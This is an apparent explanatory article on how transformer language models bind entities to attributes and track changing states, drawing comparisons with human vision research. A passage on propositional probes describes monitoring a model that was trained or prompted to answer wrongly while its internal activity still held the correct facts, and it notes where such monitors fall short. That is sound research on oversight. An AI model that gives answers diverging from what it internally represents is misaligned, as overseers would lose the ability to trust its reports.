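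Distance is another problem. Roelfsema notes that fast synchrony fades to nothing within a few millimetres, while the neurons that respond to a giraffe's head and legs can be centimetres apart. Spikes in the second visual area also lag those in the first by about 3 milliseconds. If each later stage added the same lag, spikes two stages apart would miss a 5-millisecond window.

Most of these tests concern early vision, so a brain might still use timing to hold a few facts in mind. In the most relevant study, monkeys remembered two items while researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex. The best moments for reading out the two items differed by about 5 milliseconds. But Roelfsema points out that researchers could read out both items throughout the cycle with more than 90% of the best accuracy, so the items hardly had separate time slots.

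### Binding by attention

In Anne Treisman's feature integration theory, first published in 1980, the visual system uses location to pair features. It registers colours, shapes and orientations separately and in parallel, each on its own map of the visual field. Attention then selects one location and combines the features registered there. The theory predicts that when attention is overloaded, people will see the right features in the wrong combinations.

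Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested this in 1982. They briefly showed people a few coloured letters between two digits. Participants had to report the digits, which kept their attention busy, and then the letters and their colours. Sometimes they reported a brown T after seeing a blue T and a brown R, an error Treisman and Schmidt called an illusory conjunction. People made these errors more often than they reported colours absent from the display, so misperceived colours could not explain all the errors. In some cases, though, people may still have lost the pairing and guessed among the colours they had noticed, instead of swapping the colours.

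Evidence from brain damage also supports a link between binding and attention. Balint's syndrome follows damage to both sides of the brain, in a region towards the back that includes areas directing visual attention. People with the syndrome can perceive only parts of a scene at a time and have trouble binding features. Shadlen and Movshon point out that damage to earlier visual areas causes many other deficits, but none that is obviously a failure of binding.

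Location alone can't explain how people keep track of things that move or change. Daniel Kahneman, Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed in 1992 that the visual system opens a temporary record, an object file, for each object it is following. It uses the object's current and past locations to find the file, and updates the contents as the object changes. In one kind of experiment, they briefly showed letters inside two shapes, removed the letters and moved the shapes. A single letter then appeared in one of the shapes. People named it faster if it had first appeared in that shape than if it had first appeared in the other. The visual system had apparently kept the letter linked to its shape as the shape moved.

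Roelfsema himself proposes that attention groups the parts of an object by making the neurons that represent them fire more strongly. This extra activity spreads from one part to the next until it covers the whole object, and no neuron has to detect precise timing. But extra firing marks only one group at a time, whereas synchrony, if it worked, could mark several. A brain that relied on extra firing would have to keep Ann's order apart from Bob's by attending to each in turn and storing the other somewhere.

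### What has a counterpart in a transformer?

Token positions in a transformer serve some of the same purpose as Treisman's locations, though a transformer has no firing times. Information at the same position is grouped by default. This is enough to pair "red" with "square" once the model has copied the colour to the noun's position. "Ann" and "tea" stay at separate positions, so the model still needs another way to connect them.

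Attention in a transformer supplies that connection, though it resembles human attention less than the name suggests. People attend to one or a few places at a time, while a transformer runs many attention operations in parallel at every position. In one respect, transformer attention is closer to von der Malsburg's fast-switching connections, because the model recomputes the strength of each link for every input.

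A firing time is most like Feng and Steinhardt's binding ID. Both are temporary marks that two items share, and neither carries information about the items themselves. The number of firing times is limited by how many fit into one cycle, whereas a binding ID is a long list of numbers, so the number of usable IDs depends on how much the lists overlap. Synchrony can also be written as a tensor product (the multiplication scheme from the previous section) in which each role vector has a 1 for one moment in the cycle and 0 for the rest.

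An object file corresponds loosely to the information that a model collects about a character. The main difference is that a person can revise the file, but a transformer that reads from left to right can't change an old entry. If Ann switches to wanting juice later in the text, the model has to record the change at that point.

Some researchers have built oscillations into artificial networks directly. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024) replaces ordinary units with ones that rotate, and it can combine them with standard layers, including attention. The design builds on a model of synchronisation by the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto, in which each unit has a phase $\theta_i$, its current angle on a circle:

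$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\omega_i+\sum_j K_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the unit's own speed and $K_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to unit $j$. A positive connection pulls two units towards the same phase, and a negative one pushes them towards opposite phases. In the artificial version, each unit is a vector that can rotate in more than two dimensions, which leaves more room for distinct groups than a circle does.

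These networks did better than ones with ordinary units at learning to pick out objects in images without labelled examples, and at some reasoning problems such as Sudoku. *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (2025) describes how to couple the two kinds of unit. Ordinary units represent how strongly neurons fire, and rotating units represent when they fire. But objects in an image and cells in a Sudoku grid have fixed places, so success on these tasks is weak evidence that phases could also link Ann with tea.

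## How do language models pair an entity with its attributes?

Ordinary transformers have no oscillators, but they too seem to mark the items that belong together. Feng and Steinhardt tested this with their passages about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand. According to their theory, the model does four things:

1. It gives each pair an ID, say 0 for Alice and France and 1 for Bob and Thailand.
2. At "Alice", it stores both her name and the ID.
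3. At "France", it stores both the country and the ID.
4. To answer a question about Alice, it looks for the country that has the same ID as she does.

They describe the second and third steps with two binding functions. The activity at a person's token is $\Gamma_E(e,k)$, where $e$ is the person and $k$ is the ID. The activity at a country's token is $\Gamma_A(a,k)$, where $a$ is the country. If the theory is right, nothing else at these tokens affects the answers.

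One prediction is factorizability, meaning that researchers can replace one item without disturbing the rest. As the first section described, replacing a country in LLaMA-30B changed the answer only for the person paired with it. Feng and Steinhardt also replaced a person and a country together, using activity from another passage. The model then gave the new country when asked about the new person, and spread its guesses roughly evenly when asked about the person they had replaced.

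The theory also predicts position independence, meaning that only the IDs matter, not where the tokens are in the text. LLaMA models add position information inside each attention operation instead of storing it in the residual stream, so researchers can change where in the text an activation appears to come from. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two people until they had swapped, and the answers hardly changed. When they shifted the countries, the model slightly favoured whichever country seemed to come later, regardless of which person the question was about.

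### Why adding a tag is enough

The simplest binding function would add a vector for the ID to a vector for the item:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

Addition can work here, even though the second section showed that it loses pairings, because each item has its own token position. Suppose every token has four numbers, with the drink in the first two and the tag in the last two. As before, tea is (3, 1) and coffee is (2, 2). The tag for Ann's order is (1, 0) and the tag for Bob's is (0, 1).

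| | At "tea" | At "coffee" | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann wants tea, Bob wants coffee | (3, 1, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 1) | (5, 3, 1, 1) |
| Ann wants coffee, Bob wants tea | (3, 1, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 1, 0) | (5, 3, 1, 1) |

The sums are identical, so a model storing both orders in one list would need to multiply. But a transformer keeps the two lists separate, so a query with Ann's tag can pick out her drink. In a real model, a tag is spread over thousands of numbers, and the tags on a person and a country can be different vectors, as long as the model has learned to match them.

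Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activity at the second country over many passages and subtracted the average for the first country. Because the countries varied at random, the countries' own contributions to the activity should cancel out, leaving the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference at the first country and subtracting it at the second should swap the tags. They did the same for the people.

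| Tags exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| The people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The model consistently gave each person the other's country, since choosing randomly between the two would have produced accuracy of about half, not near zero. Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original pairings. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

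The model can also reason with the altered pairings. In one task, it had to infer from the passage that Elizabeth lives in Paris, then find in a second list that the person in Paris likes tan. Swapping one set of tags cut LLaMA-65B's accuracy on this task from about 75% to about 25%.

Binding IDs, the tags that link an entity to its attributes, are not limited to a fixed set. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between the binding IDs of two entity-attribute pairs, then tried new IDs made by mixing known ones. Almost any mixture worked as long as the two new IDs were far apart, but accuracy stayed near 50% when they were close together.

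Binding IDs, the tags that link an entity to its attributes, appeared in every sufficiently large model tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and they carried over from one task to another. In a test with three people, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, tags taken from the original kind of passage gave 88%. Tags from passages that listed all the names before all the countries gave 87%, those from sentences about food gave 80%, and those from text about coloured shapes gave 71%.

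Multiple-choice questions were an exception. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, two lettered options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They then replaced the activity at the last tokens of each option with activity from a prompt in which the letters were swapped. This changed the answer almost every time, although the text at those tokens was the same in both prompts. The model had apparently copied the letter to the end of its option, so it needed no tag to link the two. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

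### Tags that record order

Feng and Steinhardt numbered their IDs only for convenience, but *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found that the model does keep track of which item came first, second and so on. The paper calls this record an ordering ID.

Each of their lists paired seven objects with boxes, as in "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and was followed by a question about one box. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the model's activations at the box's letter in the question. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the activations for the boxes lined up along one direction in the order in which the text had introduced the boxes, regardless of their letters.

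The researchers then asked about the first box and shifted the model's activity for that box along this direction in equal steps. In one list, the boxes held coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat. One step changed the answer from coffee to the stone, and two steps changed it to the map. Three steps still gave the map, and four, five and six gave the string, the watch and the meat, so the coat never came up. Each position in the list corresponds to a range of values along the direction, and equal steps can fall twice in one range and skip the next.

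An ordering ID is different from a token's position in the text. Filler such as "I see that" at the start of a list shifts every later token but leaves the order of the boxes unchanged. The filler's length had almost no correlation with where a box fell on the line. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's result, since a model that has already recorded the order need not be affected if someone moves the tokens afterwards.

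Dai and colleagues rewrote their lists so that the coffee and Box Z were scattered around the same scene, with neither inside the other. The order of the items still matched the order of the boxes almost as closely as in the original lists. So an ordering ID records order whether or not the things belong together, and the model can use matching positions to find a pair.

The models seem to use a less crude method than simple counting. When one box held several items, those items still tended to lie closer to their own box on the line than to other boxes. Simple counting would often go wrong. In "Ann sat down before Bob. Bob wants coffee and Ann wants tea", it would match Ann with coffee, because Ann is the first person and coffee is the first drink.

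### What happens in the middle of a long list

Order becomes less reliable as lists grow. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. They used ten binding tasks, with all nine models doing two of them and two models doing all ten. The models had three ways to retrieve an item:

- **Positional:** find the group by its place in the list.
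- **Lexical:** find the group by the name in the question.
- **Reflexive:** follow a pointer that leads straight to the answer's own token.

Normally all three lead to the same answer, so the team designed pairs of texts that pull them apart. Here is a café version:

- *First text:* Ann wants tea, Bob wants coffee, Carl wants juice, Dana wants milk. What does Dana want?
- *Second text:* Bob wants tea, Ann wants juice, Carl wants coffee, Dana wants milk. What does Ann want?

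By the last token of the second text, the model has built a pointer that will lead it to "juice". Researchers call this kind of retrieval a lookback. If they copy the activity at that token into the same place in the first text, where the right answer is "milk", the model's new answer depends on what the pointer contains.

| Mechanism | What the pointer contains | Where it leads in the first text | Answer |
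|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second group" | Bob's order | Coffee |
| Lexical | "The group with Ann in it" | Ann's order | Tea |
| Reflexive | "The token for juice" | Carl's order | Juice |

When the list had 20 groups, the positional pointer almost entirely determined Gemma 2 2B's answers about groups near the beginning and end, but it determined only about 20% of the answers about groups in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one the pointer indicated, which suggests that the pointer was less precise in the middle of the list.

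The lexical and reflexive pointers are more precise, and which one the model uses depends on the question. Attention reaches only earlier tokens, so the model can store information about Ann at "tea" but not the reverse. To answer "Who wants tea?", it must therefore pick up a pointer to Ann from a later token and follow it back to her name. The models relied mostly on the lexical pointer when the answer was last in its group, and on the reflexive pointer when it was first.

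The evidence for reflexive retrieval would be flawed if the copied activity already contained the word "juice" instead of a pointer to it. To check this, the team also used second texts whose answer did not appear in the first text. The model then did not output the missing word, as we would expect if the pointer had nothing to point to. When they copied activity from one layer later, the model did output the word, because by that layer it had already retrieved the word itself.

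The team combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group $i$:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead to, and each $w$ is a fitted weight. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups, and the curve is wider when $i_P$ is in the middle. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single group.

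This formula scored 0.95 for Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where 1 means that predicted and actual probabilities are identical. A positional pointer that always picked out exactly one group scored 0.44. Giving every group the same probability scored higher, at 0.50, because the pointer often gave a high probability to the wrong group. Order still matters, since the full formula's score fell to about 0.67 without the positional term. These scores are for averages over many texts, so the formula describes the model's tendencies better than it predicts any single answer.

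Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted unrelated sentences between the groups. The same mixture of mechanisms held up well at first, but as the padding grew to 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared for groups in the first half of the list, except the very first. They suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

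### A grid for several facts about each person

In most of these lists, each person has only one attribute. But if Ann wants tea and lives in Leeds, the model has to find the right fact as well as the right person. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied short stories with three people or objects and four facts about each. One set of stories gave the cities each person was born in, lived in, loved and disliked.

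The team labelled each attribute with two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, based on the order in which the story introduced them. If Brad is the first person and home city is the second relation, Brad's home city, Houston, gets the label (1, 2). They recorded the activity at each attribute's token in the middle layers of two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. They then used partial least squares, a form of regression, to find the few directions in this activity that best predict the labels.

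Between two and five directions were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly. The team plotted the attributes along the best two directions and found a rough grid, with people along one direction and relations along the other. Each cell corresponds to one combination, such as the first person and the second relation.

To test whether the models use this grid, the researchers asked them analogy questions. In one story, Sean lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. If Perm goes with Sean, then Berlin goes with Jose, because Perm is where Sean lives. Without changing the text, the researchers shifted the model's activity at "Berlin" across the grid towards 10,000 different points. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the activity was in Berlin's own cell and fell smoothly as the activity moved away. Once the activity left the cell, the model switched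 to another answer.

The researchers could also shift the question. When they moved "Perm" one step along the relation direction, the score for Jose's home city fell and the score for the next kind of fact about him rose. Moving "Jose" one step along the other direction favoured the same fact about the next person. Disturbing activity within the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, but equally strong disturbances in random directions made little difference.

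The grid kept its shape when the researchers shuffled the facts about the second and third people, so the relation number seems to reflect when the story first introduced that kind of fact, rather than word order alone. Meaning also plays a part, since relations with similar meanings, such as hating a job and disliking one, tended to lie close together. The grid's location in the model's activity varied with the story's subject matter, so directions fitted to one kind of story often worked poorly on another until the researchers corrected for the shift.

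This grid differs from Smolensky's tensor product, which holds all the pairings at once. In the cell-based representation, each attribute's token carries its own coordinates, and the grid is only a map of the possible coordinates. The coordinates also seem to combine by addition, with one amount for the person and another for the relation, so adding up several tokens would lose the pairings. For example, attributes in cells (1, 1) and (2, 2) have the same total, (3, 3), as attributes in cells (1, 2) and (2, 1), whereas a tensor product would distinguish the two cases.

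Addition is enough here because the attributes are at different tokens. It also requires fewer directions. In principle, two directions can cover three people and four relations, while a tensor product with independent roles would need twelve combinations. McCoy and colleagues' work on GPT-OSS suggests that models may still use something like a tensor product where a single token has to hold many pairs.

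### Reading out who goes with what

If a model tags the items that belong together, a researcher can use the tags to list the facts the model has taken from a text. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a tool that does this and tried it on Tulu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, with texts about two people's countries, occupations and favourite foods.

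A propositional probe works in two stages. First, four ordinary probes check every token for a name, a country, an occupation or a food. Then the tool takes each attribute it has found and assigns it to the name whose tag matches best. It scores the match between tokens $s$ and $t$ as

$$d(Z_s,Z_t)=Z_s^{\top}U S^2 U^{\top}Z_t$$

where $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ are the activity at the two tokens, $U$ picks out 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions, and $S$ gives more weight to those that matter most for binding. To find them, the researchers measured how small changes at a person's token and an attribute's token jointly affect the model's answers.

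The researchers built the probes using simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. They then interfered with the model's answers, either by putting "Always answer the opposite" at the start of the text or by training the model to give wrong answers about texts in Spanish. The table compares the facts in each text with the model's answers and with the probes' output. Each score is the number of facts in both lists divided by the number in either, so a perfect match scores 1.

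| Text | Interference | Model's answers | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | None | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | None | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | None | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates | "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories | "Always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | "Always answer the opposite" | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories | Training to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

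So a model can give the wrong answer while the right pairing is still present in its activity. This is less surprising when the model is told to answer the opposite, because it needs the right answer to avoid it. The retrained model is more informative, because the probes still recovered most of the facts even though its answers got none of them right.

The tool is less accurate as a practical monitor than it appears from the table. Each text contained six facts, and without interference the probes got all six right for 55% of the stories and 26% of the Spanish ones. The figure was 9% for the retrained model. In texts with three people, the tool was also poor at distinguishing the second person from the third. Swapping those two people's tags swapped the model's answers, so the model itself did distinguish them.

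A test of gender bias gave a more mixed result. The texts made clear, for example, that the chief executive was a woman and the nurse a man. Both the model's answers and the probes were more accurate when the facts fitted the stereotype, but the gap was smaller for the probes. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias affects both how the model forms pairings and how it uses them. The cell-based method later scored 95% on texts that fitted the stereotype and 94% on texts that did not, so some of the probes' gap may have come from the probes themselves, although the two studies used different models.

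### From attributes to attitudes

Most of these texts are simpler than an ordinary conversation. They use one-token names and state each fact plainly, and a language model wrote even the more natural stories from lists of facts. Dai and colleagues found signs of their grid in real documents only where the documents resembled their training examples. The facts also rarely change, though *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) traces a small group of attention operations that handles updated pairings. Researchers need to edit a model's internal activity, so they have worked with open models, mostly small ones.

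Identifying an attitude also requires finding the relation between a person and an attribute, which a propositional probe doesn't do. In the probe's test texts, a country always meant "lives in" and a food always meant "likes to eat", so the probe could fill in the relation from the kind of attribute. In the café example, it might link Ann with tea whether she wanted tea or hated it.

The grid has a separate direction for relations, and some of the stories included attitudes, such as loving a city or dreaming of a job. But the researchers treated these like any other fact about a person. If similar relations lie close together, a model might also confuse what Ann wants with what she likes more often than with where she lives, but nobody has tested this on the grid.

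A pairing about a state of mind has three parts, and Feng and Steinhardt tested statements with three parts. In one example, Carol from Italy likes arts and Carol from Japan likes hunting. There are also two Samuels, so a question about Carol must mention her country. Swapping tags redirected the answers almost perfectly. But in each of these tests, the two statements shared one of the three parts, as when Carol and Samuel both came from Italy, so the model had to match only one part of the question to find the answer.

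*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tested a case closer to belief, in which each of two objects had one colour in reality and another in a painting, so the model had to keep two colours for the same object apart. At an object's token, probes could read that object's colours only slightly better than the other object's, much as Bogdan and Lindsey could read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens. After about 16 sentences of filler, this advantage was gone. The study concludes that the models go back to the source when a question requires the pairing, rather than keeping it in a fixed place. If so, a monitor that checks a model's activity before anyone asks about Ann could miss a pairing the model could still retrieve.

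## What does a model do when a pairing changes?

In a story, Ann orders tea, then tells the waiter that she would rather have juice. A transformer processing the story can't erase the earlier pairing of Ann with tea, so later tokens can still retrieve it.

A model could handle a changed pairing in two ways. It could update its record after every event, storing all the current pairings at the latest token. Or it could keep the original pairings and work out the effect of the changes only when a question requires it. Updating after every event makes questions easy to answer, but much of the computation is for people nobody will ask about. Waiting until a question avoids that waste, but the model must then combine all the relevant events, in the right order, within a fixed number of layers.

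Researchers mostly study changes in pairings with the boxes task, introduced in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). A text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model completes a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". Kim and Schuster report accuracy by the number of operations that affected the queried box, because a model can do well on untouched boxes by repeating the contents listed at the start. In an earlier test with beakers of coloured liquid, always predicting the starting state would have been right 63% of the time.

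Without extra training on the task, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat Kim and Schuster's baseline, and after seven operations on a box it listed the exact contents in a little over a quarter of cases. The other models mostly repeated the starting contents. Kim and Schuster suspected that GPT-3.5 did better because it had been trained on computer code, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) later found that code training also helped open models. Given two worked examples, Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model, correctly listed the contents of 91% of boxes affected by one operation and 57% of those affected by seven.

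### Gathering the events at the end

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report those figures for Llama in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*. They also looked for a rewritten state inside CodeLlama-13B by training probes on its activity at the last word before the answer, the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the". Probes trained to read which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 12%. Probes trained only to read whether an object was in the box being asked about were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. So at that point the model seems to represent the contents of that one box and not the whole arrangement.

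The model could still have stored partial updates earlier, but the probes could not read a box's new contents from the words describing an operation. The model also did not seem to apply the operations one by one in successive layers, because a box's earlier contents were not readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant events in parallel once the question is clear. This conclusion rests partly on failed probes, and simple probes could miss a state stored in a more complicated form.

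### A tag that means "removed"

CodeLlama handles an added object, as in "Put the watch into Box 1", much as it handles the opening list, using the same kind of order information. Removing an object is harder because the text still mentions it, so the model can still attend to it.

The model tags the object as removed, which makes it a less likely answer than the other objects. Probes could read this tag at both the object's token and the box's number. Erasing it at the box's number did not change the answers, but erasing it at the object's token brought the removed object back as an answer. The tag the model uses therefore records that the object was removed, but not which box it was removed from.

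In the original boxes task, this shortcut never causes an error because each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations where it should cause one. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object, and how many of those errors disappeared when the researchers cancelled the tag.

| Text | Question | Left out, CodeLlama-13B | Left out, Llama 3.1 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
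|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The pills example is the cleanest test. In the hat example, a human reader might also assume that the speaker meant Box 3. In the peach example, cancelling a tag isn't enough, because the model also has to register that the peach went back in after it came out. The larger model made this mistake only about three times, so its repair rate on the peach example means little. All the repair rates are for whichever single layer worked best, so they are somewhat inflated.

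If Ann and Bob both want tea and Ann stops wanting it, a tag of this kind could cancel Bob's goal as well. Tang and colleagues tested only objects in boxes, so whether this happens with goals is an open question.

### One swap, step by step

Oh and Demberg studied a change that affects two pairings at once. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then says to swap the items of Box R and Box S, and asks what Box R contains. They propose that the model finds the answer like this:

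1. It gives each box and its object a shared binding ID: 0 for Box R and the rabbit, 1 for Box S and the sock, 2 for Box T and the toy.
2. At the swap, it leaves these IDs alone and keeps only the information that 0 and 1 have changed places.
3. When the question mentions Box R, it starts from ID 0 and converts it to 1.
4. It looks for the object with ID 1 and finds the sock, at the token where the text first mentioned it.

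The third step is a small function applied at readout:

$$\rho(0)=1,\qquad \rho(1)=0,\qquad \rho(2)=2$$

Patching in Gemma 2 9B supports this account. Information about the sock went directly from the word "sock" to the answer, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. Oh and Demberg also patched the full stop after the swap. If the model had stored the whole new arrangement there, the patch should have changed its answers about all three boxes, but it changed only the answer about the box in the original question. The test could have missed a new arrangement spread over several tokens. The results were similar with five boxes and a second, irrelevant swap.

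Oh and Demberg then looked for the parts of the model responsible. Each layer runs several attention operations side by side, called attention heads, and Gemma 2 9B has 672 of them. Oh and Demberg replaced the signals passing between heads with signals from texts whose boxes held different objects, and kept the heads where this most impaired the model's ability to give the right answer. After pruning, 38 remained. One passes on information about the swap, nine use it to update the position, 17 direct the model to the right place and 11 retrieve the object.

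With only these 38 heads working normally, accuracy was 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads scored 0.34, about the same as guessing among three objects. But the right answer's average lead over the other candidates fell from 8.9 points in the full model to 2.8 in the 38-head circuit.

Oh and Demberg tested whether the 17 heads carry the object itself or only a pointer to it. They wrote a second text that listed Box S before Box R, so that the answer was in the first sentence instead of the second. They then copied the heads' attention weights, which determine where in the text the heads read from, into the original run. If these weights work as a pointer, the model should now read from the first sentence of the original text, which contains the rabbit. The rabbit's score rose by 6.79, enough to multiply its odds against a rival with an unchanged score by almost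 900.

As a control, they copied attention weights from a text with the boxes in the original order but different objects, including an egg. The egg's score rose by only 0.26. Attention weights contain no words, so a small effect is roughly what one would expect, and the rabbit result is more informative.

The evidence that these heads work by matching IDs varies more between models. In Gemma 2 9B, changing the ID in the query moved the heads' main focus to the other pairing in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change. Changing the IDs in both the query and the keys mostly cancelled the effect, as expected if the heads match IDs. Gemma 3 12B showed a much weaker version of this pattern. In two Llama models, changing the keys accounted for most of the effect, and changing both sides did not cancel it. All four models seem to compute the swap at readout, but not all in the same way.

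### When changes pile up

Suppose the text swaps Box R with Box S, and then Box S with Box T. To find what is in Box S, the model has to work backwards. Box S got its object from Box T in the second swap, and the first swap did not touch Box T, so the answer is the toy. Following the swaps in text order instead leads from Box S to Box R and gives the rabbit, which is wrong. A model that collects events in parallel therefore has to keep track of their order, and CodeLlama's trouble with the peach suggests that this tracking can fail after just two events.

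Transformers can learn a better method. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained or fine-tuned models on sequences of reshuffles. The models learned to combine neighbouring reshuffles into one, then combine the results in the same way until one remained. Eight reshuffles take three rounds and 1,024 take ten, so a fixed number of layers can in principle handle long sequences. Tang and colleagues suspect that models don't do this with the boxes because the operations name the objects, and picking names out of the text usually works.

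The kind of change matters as much as the number. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four levels of difficulty, which in the café would be:

- **Fixed:** Ann wants tea and never changes her mind.
- **Overwritten:** Ann switches to juice.
- **Self-referential:** Ann wants one more sugar than before.
- **Swapped:** Ann and Bob exchange orders.

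The researchers trained small models on sequences of up to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the fixed and overwritten kinds but failed on much longer sequences, and they never fully learned swaps, even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a design that carries a stored state forward and rewrites it as it reads, handled the first three kinds at every length, but it also failed on longer sequences of swaps. This is good evidence that rewriting a stored state works better for long sequences, at least when the model is trained specifically for the task. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a small language model fine-tuned to update a state while reading.

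### Writing the steps down

Written-out reasoning lets an ordinary transformer update a pairing by writing a new line, such as "Ann now wants juice", from which later tokens can retrieve the updated pairing. Tang and colleagues found that the information at a box's number about what had been removed from the box became harder to read as operations accumulated. They suggest that written steps would also help by reducing how long that information has to last.

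In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested how reasoning affected an agent that had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. A background program sometimes flipped a file's lock and announced which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The agent could always work this out from the history in its prompt. With reasoning, the share of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file that targeted locked files fell from 22.8% to between 1.4% and 2.3%. For Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

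Most of the benefit came from reasoning just before each action. Deleting earlier reasoning between turns raised Qwen3-8B's error rate by only half a percentage point, though keeping it helped more in episodes twice as long.

Outdated notes can also cause errors. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the program then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file 31 times when its notes were still in the prompt and 10 times when they were not. With both the notes and fresh reasoning, it still did so 21 times. In all the remaining errors, the file's lock had also flipped earlier in the episode. Numbering the announcements roughly halved these errors, which suggests that the model had been confusing one event with another.

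An accurate table of the locks worked less well than the model's own reasoning. Having the right pairings in the prompt was evidently not enough, because the model also had to use them when choosing what to do.

### Larger models and ordinary stories

Outsiders can't run these patching experiments on closed commercial models, but the models' errors are compatible with the same weakness. In the four-level benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well when values were fixed or overwritten. Their accuracy fell to chance on self-referential changes and swaps once the text reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These are reasoning models, so written-out reasoning has not removed the problem. An ordinary change of mind, like Ann's switch to juice, is an overwrite, which these models handle well.

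*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that as the number of steps grew, ChatGPT more often kept an earlier error or altered something that no step had changed.

The boxes task may also make models look worse than they are on normal text. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories about someone tidying a room and asked where an object had ended up. On open questions with a time limit, people's accuracy fell from 87% with one object to 65% with three. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect throughout. Even a model with 410 million weights matched people on an easier test, which only required giving the right continuation a higher probability than a wrong one.

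These stories involve only a few moves, and the last sentence to mention an object usually gives its location, so a model could often answer from that sentence alone, without cancelling or combining anything. Drożdż and Heilbron leave open whether the mechanisms found in the boxes task also operate in more natural text.

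## When does a model lose or swap pairings?

If eight guests in the café each order a drink and nobody changes their mind, a model only has to store eight pairings and retrieve the right one. Small models often fail even at this. They fail more often when there are more pairings, when other stored items are more similar to the right one, and when a sentence puts two pairings on the same token.

### Too many pairings

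*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures how many pairings open models can handle. Each text paired $K$ nouns with arbitrary action words and ended with a question about which action went with one of the nouns. An answer counted as correct if the model scored the right word above the 24 other action words in the experiment, so guessing would succeed 4% of the time.

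Accuracy falls gradually as $K$ grows, so a single figure for capacity depends on where one draws the line. Ravulapalli and Chadha draw it halfway. If $p(K)$ is the accuracy with $K$ pairings and $b$ is the accuracy of guessing, the share of performance that remains is

$$r(K)=\frac{p(K)-b}{p(1)-b}$$

and $K_{50}$ is the number of pairings at which $r$ falls to one half. A model that gets a single pairing right 95% of the time reaches its $K_{50}$ when its accuracy is down to about 50%, which is too low for most practical purposes. The steepness of the decline varied between models. With a steepness near the middle of the range, a model with a $K_{50}$ of 18 would keep 90% of its performance only up to two pairings.

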